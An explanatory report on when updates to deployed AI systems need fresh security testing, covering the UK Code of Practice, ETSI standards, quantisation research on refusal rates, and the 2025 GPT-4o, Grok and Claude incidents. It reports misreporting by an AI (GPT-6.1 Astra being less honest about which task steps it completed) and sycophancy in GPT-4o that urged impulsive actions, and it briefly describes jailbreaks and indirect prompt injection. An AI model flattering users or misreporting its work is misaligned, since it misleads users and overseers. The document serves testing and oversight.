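# What counts as a major update to an AI model, and when an updated model needs new security testing

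## What an update to a deployed AI model can change

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned in training, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text in reply to text. Businesses build these models into customer service, search and office software. After release, developers retrain the models, businesses reword the models' instructions, and engineers replace the software that runs them. Here, an update means any change to a deployed system that can alter its behaviour.

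A security test examines a system as it was on the day of the test, so when the system is updated, someone has to decide whether the result still holds. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and the European standard built on it recommend that developers test a "major" update as though it were a new model. Neither document defines "major", and any definition has to start from what an update can change.

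### The layers of a customer-service assistant

A retailer might offer customers an AI assistant on its website using a language model rented from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The website exchanges messages with the model through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for requests and replies between programs. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* uses a similar example: a small retail business whose chatbot answers shopping queries, recommends products and tracks orders. Under the Code, the provider is a developer and the retailer is a system operator, though an operator that adapts the model becomes a developer too.

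At least six parts of this assistant can change.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | Would the retailer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds | The provider; also the retailer, if it has the model trained further | Only if the provider announces the change or gives the new weights a new name |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the shopper's message | The retailer | Yes, if staff keep a record of edits |
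| Guardrails | Rules and filters that limit what the assistant accepts, says or does | The retailer and the provider, each for its own filters | Its own, yes; the provider's, perhaps only when replies start to differ |
| Tools and permissions | Actions open to the assistant, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund | The retailer, and the owner of any outside tool | Usually, except for changes inside an outside tool |
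| Documents | Price lists, policies and product pages that the assistant consults | The retailer's staff and suppliers | Often not, since editing a web page does not look like changing an AI system |
| Serving software | The programs that run the weights and carry text in and out | The provider, or the retailer if it hosts the model itself | Rarely, without an announcement |

Changing a model's weights takes training. A developer can train a new model from the beginning or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a retailer's past support conversations. Nobody can tell from the new weights which answers will change, so the practical way to find out is to ask both versions the same questions.

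The system prompt is much easier to alter. An employee can change the assistant's manner or lift a restriction by typing a sentence. The Code recommends an audit log of such edits partly for this reason, and Sotiropoulos recommends that the retailer also log changes to its API settings. An unedited prompt can also work differently after the model changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2, released in November, changed how the API handles its top-level instructions field, and points customers to recommended adjustments.

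Both the retailer and the provider can run guardrails. The retailer might block replies that contain card numbers, while the provider runs its own filters. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it introduced a monitor that checks some of the model's work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. Tools can change even faster. Since 30 October, businesses that use OpenAI's service for building agents have been able to replace an agent's whole list of tools mid-session, so an assistant may gain new abilities during a conversation.

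A model's training data does not contain today's prices, so many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the user's message. New text in the collection can change the answers while the model stays the same. In early 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, told shoppers about its "mother" and misquoted the prices of basic items. Uri Gal writes in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that the family talk appears to have come from scripts several years old, which were triggered when a shopper typed something resembling a date of birth. Gal suggests that a weak link to live price data caused the wrong prices. Both faults could occur without any change to the language model.

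It can be hard for outsiders to tell which layer caused a change in a chatbot's behavior. In January 2024, the parcel company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem about its own uselessness. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that DPD blamed an error "after a system update" the day before, which could refer to a change in any row of the table.

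### Serving software and quantisation

The last layer is the least visible. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later it fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, but kept the model names the same. The bug was in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers a model can process. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, since results from those three days came from the version with the bug.

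Quantisation changes how the software stores the weights. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which cuts the model to about a quarter of its size and lets it run on cheaper machines. The retailer would have to decide whether to use a quantised model if it stopped renting and hosted an openly available model on its own computers, perhaps using a compressed copy made by a third party.

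Compressed copies of a model usually answer ordinary questions about as well as the original, but they may not refuse the same harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, built from six small models. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored higher than the original on text quality.

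The effect does not always run in that direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of three to four billion weights each. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (messages written to talk a model out of its rules), down from 45.0% at full precision. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at judging harm. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often at 4 bits in a harsher test, in which Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply and the model continued it. An automated judge found harmful content in 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's continuations, compared with 18.0% of the original's. The third model showed no significant change.

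Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors, keeping their size but destroying their pattern, and the average effect fell close to zero. So the effect depends on the pattern of the errors, and the number of bits alone does not predict it. The two studies agree that Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, changed refusals little or not at all. All of these models are far smaller than the ones a retailer would rent from a leading provider, so the percentages may not apply to those larger models.

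### Snapshots and aliases

The retailer's software specifies a model by name in each request. The name can refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version and often has a date in its name, or be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot. With an alias, the retailer can get new weights without changing anything.

Anthropic's snapshots and aliases are easy to confuse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the name ending in 20250929 is a snapshot and the shorter "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias. When a new snapshot of one of these older models appears, Anthropic typically moves the alias to it within about a week. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that names from the 4.6 generation onwards have no date, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Google redirects aliases such as "gemini-flash-latest" with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and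 they may lead to a preview or experimental model. OpenAI's "chat-latest" follows the model in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI moved it in June, August, October and November 2026, and recommends other models for production use.

A retailer that wants stability can pin its assistant to a snapshot. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's 2023 explanation for allowing this, which was that a new version may do better on most measures but still get worse at some tasks. Pinning mostly delays change, since providers eventually retire old snapshots. It also means that a provider may have many versions in service at once.

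The system behind a pinned model name can still change. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration under an existing name, but says that the surrounding infrastructure can change, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word. It warns of occasional minor differences in behaviour as a result. Changes to the safety classifiers are a particular concern for security testers, because the classifiers are part of what an attacker has to get past.

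### What a security test examines

Security testing checks whether an attacker can make a system leak data, break its rules or take harmful actions. The best-known form for conventional IT systems is the penetration test, in which authorised testers try to breach a system with the tools and techniques an attacker might use. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it to a doctor's health check. Testers hired by the retailer would probe the website, the order database and the accounts that connect both to the assistant.

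Red teaming, as AI developers use the term, mainly tests the model's behaviour. People or programs act as attackers and adapt their messages to the model's replies. They might try to extract another shopper's address or persuade the assistant to approve a refund. They might also plant instructions in a product page for the assistant to retrieve, which is called indirect prompt injection. How much they find depends on their skill and time, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of security than a successful one is of a vulnerability.

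A regression test is a more mechanical check, in which the tester reruns a fixed set of questions or attacks after a change to see whether anything that worked has broken. Kadadekar in effect ran one by giving every compressed copy the same questions under the same settings. A regression test can catch only the failures that its questions cover. For example, nine of Kadadekar's copies would have passed a test that measured only text quality.

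Even small disturbances to a language model can change its replies. Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which are so close to the originals that they should behave identically. Even so, the judgment of whether a reply was harmful changed for between 3% and 10% of prompts, depending on the model. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence about an update's effect, and a tester has to compare rates over many prompts.

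All of these tests are run on the assembled system, so their results apply to one combination of weights, prompt, guardrails, tools, documents and software. Suppose red teamers find that a shopper can talk the retailer's assistant into ignoring its instructions, while the assistant's only tool looks up that shopper's own order. The retailer might reasonably treat this as a minor flaw. If it later adds a refund tool, the same trick can cost it money, even though the weights and prompt haven't changed. The test report accurately described the system only as it was before the retailer added that tool.

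Guidance on conventional penetration testing already allows for this. The UK Health Security Agency's standard *Penetration testing* recommends using test environments that closely mirror the live service and reviewing the scope of testing when the architecture changes. *Test and verify security*, from the New South Wales government's Digital NSW, advises a penetration test before and after a service goes live and again after any significant change.

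### Why software version numbers do not settle the matter

Ordinary software has a widely used way of marking major changes. Preston-Werner's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* uses three-part version numbers, such as 3.1.0. Developers raise the first part, the major number, for a change that breaks compatibility with existing uses, the second for a new feature that keeps compatibility, and the third for a bug fix that keeps it. After releasing a version, they must release any change to it under a new number.

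Before semantic versioning, a new major version number often marked a redesign and came with a marketing push, as Preston-Werner (2022) recalls in *Major version numbers are not sacred*. Under semantic versioning, an update is major if it breaks compatibility with other programs that rely on the software's public interface. A tiny change can therefore raise the major number, while a large internal rewrite need not. Developers must declare the public interface precisely so that changes can be checked against it.

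A language model also has an interface in this sense, and an update can break it. GPT-6 Astra does not support custom settings for the randomness of replies, which a customer moving from an older model might well have been using. Under semantic versioning, the loss of such a setting would be a major change, and the retailer's programmers would soon discover it from error messages.

But the interface specifies only the form of requests and replies, and almost nothing about what the model will write. No document lists the correct response to every message a shopper might send, so there is no declared behaviour for a new snapshot to violate. An updated model can accept the same requests, return replies in the same format, and still reveal a discount code that its predecessor kept secret. Semantic versioning would class that update as compatible. OpenAI's image fix in September would have counted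 as a patch, the smallest category, even though it came with advice to rerun evaluations.

Providers' own practice reflects this gap. OpenAI's *API Overview* says the company uses semantic versioning for its client libraries, the ready-made code that customers use to reach its models. It tells customers to expect the models' behaviour to change between snapshots, and advises them to pin a version and run their own evaluations. Anthropic's model names contain a major and sometimes a minor number, as in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its page on versioning gives no rule linking either number to changes in behaviour. A retailer that moves from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5 can tell from the number that the model is new, but has to test whether its assistant still protects confidential information.

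## The British and European standard that asks for major updates to be tested as new models

One sentence of the British Code recommends testing a major update as a new model. The UK government edited that sentence once, after a public consultation. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then adopted it verbatim, and neither body added a definition of "major".

### From security guidelines to a European standard

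The Code grew out of the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. According to the copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), they are aimed mainly at providers of AI systems that use models hosted by an organisation or reached through external APIs, a group that includes the retailer.

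The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based a draft code on the guidelines and invited comments on it from 15 May to 9 August 2024 in the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Provision 11.3 of the draft covered major updates and became provision 11.2 in the final Code of January 2025. DSIT had planned from the start to take the text to a standards body, and ETSI (2025) published it in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. In December, ETSI published the full European standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

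| Text | Date | Which updates | What developers should carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Code, provision 11.3 | May 2024 | "major system updates" | "a new testing and evaluation process for each" |
| UK Code, provision 11.2 | January 2025 | "major AI system updates" | "a new security testing and evaluation process" |
| TS 104 223, provision 5.4.1-2 | April 2025 | Same as the UK Code | Same as the UK Code |
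| EN 304 223, provision 5.4.1-2 | December 2025 | Same as the UK Code | Same as the UK Code |

The UK government added "AI", added "security" and deleted "for each". It explained only the addition of "security". In *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT wrote that it wanted to make clear that the new testing should focus on security. Under the draft, a developer might also have had to recheck accuracy and general usefulness. The deletion of "for each" may have been simple tidying, but it gives developers slightly more flexibility, because the final wording could allow one round of tests to cover several major updates.

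The sentence also applies to major updates of an AI *system*, but its instruction is to treat them as new versions of a *model*. ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content or decisions, for objectives set by people. It defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that produces an inference or prediction from input data. By these definitions, the retailer's whole assistant is an AI system, including its prompt, filters and tools, and the rented model is one part of it. Adding a refund tool could therefore be a major update even though the weights stay the same.

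The European standard defines 19 terms, including "prompt", "guardrails", "prediction" and the overlapping terms "training" and "model training", but it doesn't define "update", "version" or "major". The glossary in the British Code doesn't define them either.

Between the April specification and the December standard, ETSI put the text through a formal approval procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. National adoption does not make the standard law. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no linked directive or regulation.

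### A recommendation among requirements

In the Code, the UK government uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the provision on major updates uses "should". The Code is voluntary, but the government expects any organisation that wants to say it follows the Code to meet at least all the "shall" provisions. A developer could skip the new tests after every major update and still meet that minimum. In the official implementation guide, which is stricter, Sotiropoulos expects organisations to follow the Code's recommendations too, unless one does not apply to the type of model they use.

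Some of the neighbouring provisions are firmer and apply whether or not an update is major. Under provision 3.1.1, developers and operators shall deal with any security risks that arise when they add or update a setting or configuration option. The draft covered only new settings, and DSIT added updates after the consultation. Provision 8.3 counts system prompts as configuration, so even a one-line edit to the retailer's prompt arguably calls for checking the security risks, though not for testing. Under provision 7.3, which DSIT also added after the consultation, developers and operators shall rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use.

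Provision 9.1 may turn the recommendation into a requirement. It obliges developers to ensure that every model, application and system they release has gone through security testing. Developers would still be free to choose how to label an update, but one that they accept as major and therefore treat as a new version would need security testing before release. The Code does not make this link explicit, and a developer could reply that changing a model already in service is not a release.

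The draft also required developers and operators to plan for regular security audits (provision 11.1). Such an audit examines the current system, including any changes that nobody called major. DSIT deleted the provision, explaining that other parts of the Code already dealt with security updates. The final Code recommends, but does not require, that developers and operators monitor their systems for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security.

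### Why an old test result stops applying

The case for retesting can be set out in five steps.

1. A security test provides evidence about the version that the testers attacked.
2. An update produces a different version, and a change to any layer, from the weights to the serving software, can alter how the system behaves under attack.
3. Developers cannot reliably predict that effect from the change itself.
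4. So the old result does not show that the new version is secure.
5. Developers should therefore test the new version as they would test a new model.

The first four steps apply to every update, from a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt to a complete retraining, and none of them depends on the word "major". The third step depends on evidence. Kadadekar's tests of compressed models provide some, since rounding the weights was enough to make several models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

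Only the fifth step needs the word "major", because a full set of tests takes time and money. Delay is also a security risk. Sotiropoulos warns that attackers can exploit a known vulnerability while its fix is delayed, so requiring a red team to test every patch would leave some systems exposed for longer. The cost is unclear. When DSIT asked organisations whether the Code would have financial or other effects on them, 62% of the 65 that answered said yes, but very few gave figures.

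A full retest is worth its cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that an update has introduced a weakness the retest would find, *L* is the loss if an attacker found it first, and *C* is the cost of the retest, including the delay. As an invented example, suppose *C* is £20,000, *p* is 1% and *L* is £500,000. The expected loss is £5,000, so the retailer would do better to run a cheaper check. If the assistant can also issue refunds, the same weakness might cost £5 million. The expected loss is then £50,000, which justifies the full retest even though the update is no more likely to have gone wrong. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide on its own, because the need for new tests depends on both how likely the update is to have weakened the system and how much damage a weakness could now do.

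A developer has to decide whether an update is major before deciding whether to test it, but can't know the update's effect on security without testing. A definition based on what the developer did, such as retraining the model or adding a tool, can be applied in advance, but it will miss small changes with large effects. A definition based on how much the system's behaviour has changed would catch more of those, but someone has to run at least a few tests before applying it.

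The fourth step needs a qualification, because old test results can still be useful after the system changes. If the retailer rewrites the assistant's greeting, last month's penetration test of the order database is still good evidence about that database. How much the old evidence weakens depends on what changed. Treating an update as a new model assumes that none of the old evidence still applies, which is more cautious than many updates require. For a change that seems small, a regression test is a reasonable compromise, provided its questions cover attacks as well as ordinary use.

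A security test result can go out of date without any update to the model, because attackers learn new methods. One company told techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, that an organisation restoring a system to an earlier state should check that state against newer attacks. It also warned that an attacker might force such a restoration as a step towards a deeper break-in. Returning to a tested version may therefore call for new tests. A rule that requires testing only after major updates would miss both cases.

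### techUK's objections and the government's reply

techUK has more than 1,000 member companies. It responded to the draft in techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), dated 9 August. It broadly supported principle 11, the group of provisions on maintenance, but wrote that it wasn't clear what would constitute a major update or who would monitor this. It saw the same lack of definitions throughout the draft, and noted that standards always set out their scope and definitions before anything else that users must follow. One member added that putting a new model into service is complicated in practice, and that a company may be running many versions at once.

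The complaint about the definition is hard to answer. If two providers made the same change to similar models, one could commission a month of red teaming, the other could do nothing, and both could say they had followed the recommendation. The retailer would learn little from either provider's statement unless it knew how that provider defines a major update.

Under the final Code, developers shall keep an audit trail covering the management of models, datasets and prompts over their lifetime. They should also log changes to system prompts and other configuration, and share their test findings with operators. An outsider with access to all these records could see which updates the developer had tested as new models, but the Code doesn't assign anyone to inspect them. It also lets developers decide whether an update is major, and they have a reason to call it minor because they pay for the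 tests.

The provision seems to assume that one version replaces another, which makes it hard to count updates when versions run in parallel. If a provider changes a safety filter that serves five models, for example, it is unclear whether that counts as one major update or five. The draft's wording, "for each", would at least have discouraged the provider from testing the filter with one model and assuming the rest were fine.

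If provision 11.2 of the voluntary code became law with its current vague wording, a regulator would have to decide what it means before enforcing it. techUK pointed out that the government had later turned parts of an earlier voluntary code, on consumer products that connect to the internet, into law, which it estimated took about eight years. DSIT said that it would keep working with industry to determine whether AI needed regulatory action.

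In its reply, the UK government reported that 89% of the 101 responses on principle 11 supported including it, with 5% opposed and 6% unsure. These figures do not resolve techUK's point, because the question was about the principle as a whole, which techUK also supported. The count appears to treat a trade association's answer as one response, however many companies it represents. DSIT renumbered the provision from 11.3 to 11.2 and clarified that the new testing should be about security, but did not supply a definition.

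DSIT's general reason for leaving out detail was that it did not want to make the Code prescriptive. It also cited support for the existing level of detail. When it asked whether the Code's actions were detailed enough to help improve AI security, 45% of the 107 responses were "yes", 32% were "no" and 23% were "don't know". DSIT describes the 45% as a majority, but it is less than half.

Flexible wording is defensible because the Code covers hospital chatbots, fraud detectors and the largest language models, and a precise threshold that suited one might be useless for another. A threshold set in 2024 could also be out of date by 2026. But flexible wording relies on each organisation to judge its own updates well, and DSIT's evidence suggests that many would struggle. In a survey commissioned by the UK government of 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it, 47% had no cyber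 security practices specifically for AI and another 13% were unsure whether they had any.

### Four examples in the implementation guide

DSIT commissioned the implementation guide for organisations that wanted more detail. Its entry on provision 11.2 recommends a security assessment, including penetration testing and red teaming of the model, for any major update. Sotiropoulos gives an example for each of the four kinds of organisation used throughout the guide.

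| Organisation | Update in the example | Suggested testing |
|---|---|---|
| A business with a chatbot built on a rented language model | Switching to "a new major version" of the model | Automated tests that the guardrails still work |
| A software company with a fraud detection model | "Major retraining" with new datasets | Tests of whether an attacker can fool the model with altered inputs |
| A provider of a large language model | "A major new version" with additional API endpoints, the addresses to which other programs send requests | Penetration tests and red teaming |
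| A small organisation that releases its model openly | "A major update" | Red teaming by outside experts, for example for poisoned training data, with a record of any fixes |

All four examples use the word "major" to describe the update, so they can't explain what it means. A fraud detection company can learn from them that it should test its model after major retraining, but not whether its monthly retraining is major. The fourth example describes the update only as major.

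The examples are more useful as a list of warning signs, because replacing the underlying model, training on new data and opening new routes into the system could all plausibly weaken its defences. Provision 11.2 is addressed to developers, who include anyone who creates an AI system. In the first example, the guide applies the provision to a business that has built a chatbot on another company's model. So the retailer, which also rents its model, should run its own tests when it switches to a new one, even if the provider has already tested it.

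But the list has large gaps as a definition. None of the examples involves a rewritten system prompt, a weaker guardrail, a new document collection or a compressed copy of the same weights. The chatbot example depends on the model provider's own version numbers, and no published rule ties those numbers to changes in behaviour. A move from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5 looks like a new major version. What the retailer should do is much less clear if it uses an alias such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", which has no version number.

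The guide's advice on routine updates, under provision 11.1, makes it harder to tell which updates are major. The chatbot business patches its software packages every week and uses automated regression tests to catch anything that breaks, which seems a sensible example of a minor update. But the organisation with the open model also sends out new model weights through automatic updates, testing them for vulnerabilities in the process. New weights alone therefore don't make an update major under the guide. Some releases of new weights need outside red teamers and others can go through an automated process, but the guide does not explain how to tell them apart.

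It is also inconsistent about how much testing a major update needs. The general advice is to do penetration testing and red teaming after any major update, but the chatbot business only has to run automated checks on its guardrails. Perhaps Sotiropoulos assumed that the model's provider would have done the more demanding testing. If so, the amount of testing depends on an organisation's place in the supply chain as well as on the update, which is reasonable but should have been stated.

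The guide defines "regularly" as being as often as the system's risks and operational needs require, from continuously or daily where the risk is high to quarterly or annually where it is low. A similar note could have tied "major" to risk. For example, an update might count as major if it gives the system access to more sensitive data or more powerful actions, or if it changes a part of the system that the last security test relied on. Developers would still have to use their judgment, but they would know which factors to consider.

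### Whether later documents settle the question

In May 2025, ETSI published its own guide, the *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128). Like its British predecessor, it explains the provisions through scenarios and examples that it describes as non-exhaustive. It has a short entry on the provision about major updates. The guide cannot define "major" for the standard, because EN 304 223 lists it among documents that may be useful but are not required for conformance.

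An answer is more likely to come from TS 104 216, a document ETSI has planned to explain how to evaluate AI systems against the standard. An assessor checking the provision on major updates would have to decide which changes in a developer's records called for new tests, and would struggle to do so consistently without a working definition. In January 2026 Wired-Gov, a news service for the British public sector, reported that TS 104 216 was still in development. EN 304 223 lists both it and the guide as references that are not required for conformance.

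The same report said that the government would soon update the British Code to match the European standard. This provision would not change, because the two texts already word it the same way. The government would have to go beyond the standard to define the term.

ETSI has also planned a report on generative AI, TR 104 159. According to Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, the report will be more prescriptive than EN 304 223 where necessary. Its announced subjects are deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so it seems unlikely to define a major update.

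Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, relies less on whether an update is labelled major. Announcing it in January 2026, ETSI (2026) argued that audits carried out at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. The specification describes automated, continuing checks of whether a system still meets its requirements, including those on security. This applies the reasoning behind provision 11.2 to every change. A developer with such checks would not have to sort updates into major and minor before looking for problems, but someone would still have to decide how much the results could change before the red team had to test the system again.

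## Three changes that passed as routine: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to undo changes to their chatbots that had seemed routine or had escaped review. OpenAI had retrained a model's weights, xAI's model had received altered instructions, and Anthropic had changed the software that runs its models. Each company publicly explained what went wrong in enough detail to judge whether a rule about major updates would have helped.

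In these incidents, the chatbots flattered people, posted hateful messages or gave poor answers. None of the companies reported that an attacker had stolen data or taken control of a system, so the incidents are only indirect evidence of how updates affect security. They are good evidence of how companies misjudge updates before release.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a retrained one, and it completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, by OpenAI's count in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

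OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the importance given to each shapes the model's final behaviour. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

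OpenAI did test the combined version. It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, along with safety evaluations that could block a launch. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to see how they reacted. The results were good, but the safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. The A/B test also relied on signs that users liked the replies, which the new training signal rewarded too, so a model trained to please people was likely to do well on it.

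Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and chose to launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The emergency edit was also an update to a live system, and OpenAI does not mention any testing of it in its account.

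It is unclear whether OpenAI itself counted the April update as major. The company wrote that it had released five "major updates" to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but did not say whether this was one of them. It also wrote that it had expected "a fairly subtle update" and so had not announced it.

Calling the update major would probably not have been enough to catch the model's flattery. Under provision 11.2 of the British Code, OpenAI would have repeated its security tests and perhaps added red teaming, which the company reserved for frontier models and risky new product features. But the flattery put ordinary users at risk without any attacker. The draft Code's broader wording might have covered it.

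The missing test is fairly simple. A tester could give the old and new versions the same messages, in which people state false beliefs or announce reckless plans, and count how often each version agrees. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. The update may also have made GPT-4o easier to attack, since a model trained to please might give in sooner to a shopper who insists on an undeserved refund, but OpenAI published no measurements of this.

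OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It planned a trial phase with volunteers for some updates, and said it would announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but applied this lesson to what it tells users. It did not promise the same tests for every update, so it would still need to decide which updates are major.

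A case from September 2026 suggests that OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and found it less honest about which steps of a task it had carried out. *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch, while *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay. OpenAI also told reporters that the model had made leaps in completing tasks, so the small change in version number from GPT-6 Astra was a poor guide to how much the model had changed.

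### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can get a public reply from it on the social network X by typing "@grok" in a post.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a person who had asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompt edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had given a similar explanation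 for an incident in February.

A rule about testing major updates can't help when the person making a change avoids review. A test with unrelated questions would have exposed the fault, but xAI first needed a technical barrier, such as software that blocks a new prompt until a second person approves it. The company promised additional checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. IT-Online reported that xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on each change.

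At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot, accidentally adding a set of discarded instructions to the ones Grok was using. xAI (2025) stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

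xAI's engineers looked for the cause using ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. They blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. A retailer might well give its own assistant the last two instructions. On X, those two led Grok to match the tone of a thread even when it contained hate speech.

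This explanation may be incomplete, because Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also changed Grok's regular system prompt at around the same time. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that the line about offending people was missing from the history of Grok's published prompts. xAI was updating that public record by hand, so outsiders could not rely on it to show everything the model received.

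xAI had a demanding test process for new models. Before connecting one to Grok's account on X, staff test the model alone and then the assembled system, with red teaming and trials of the prompt on a range of user types. The company wrote that it also tests other changes to Grok before release, but did not specify which tests this code update had passed. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked whether xAI had followed a different process for these updates.

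A rule covering only new weights would have missed the July update. The European standard's term "AI system updates" is broad enough to include it, but someone at xAI would still have had to recognise a code change as major when its most important effect was accidental. A more reliable safeguard is to compare the full text that reaches the model before and after every change. Ordinary software can do this and would have shown the extra lines immediately. A regression test could then replay threads containing extremist posts to see how Grok responds. xAI ran simulations of this kind after the incident to confirm that its repair had worked.

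The July failure is the closest of these incidents to a security problem. xAI wrote that the discarded instructions had made Grok "susceptible" to other users' posts, and that xAI had disabled the bot because of increased abuse. Strangers' posts had gained more influence over Grok's replies, much as an attacker's text does in indirect prompt injection. The result was hate speech, but in the retailer's assistant the same susceptibility could expose private data or cost money.

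### Anthropic's faults in serving Claude

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually attributed the problems to three bugs in its infrastructure, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Servers configured for very long inputs answered ordinary requests, with worse results | Claude Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September and complete by 18 September |
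| Corrupted output | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Faulty selection of the next word | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable word | Claude Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Change reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

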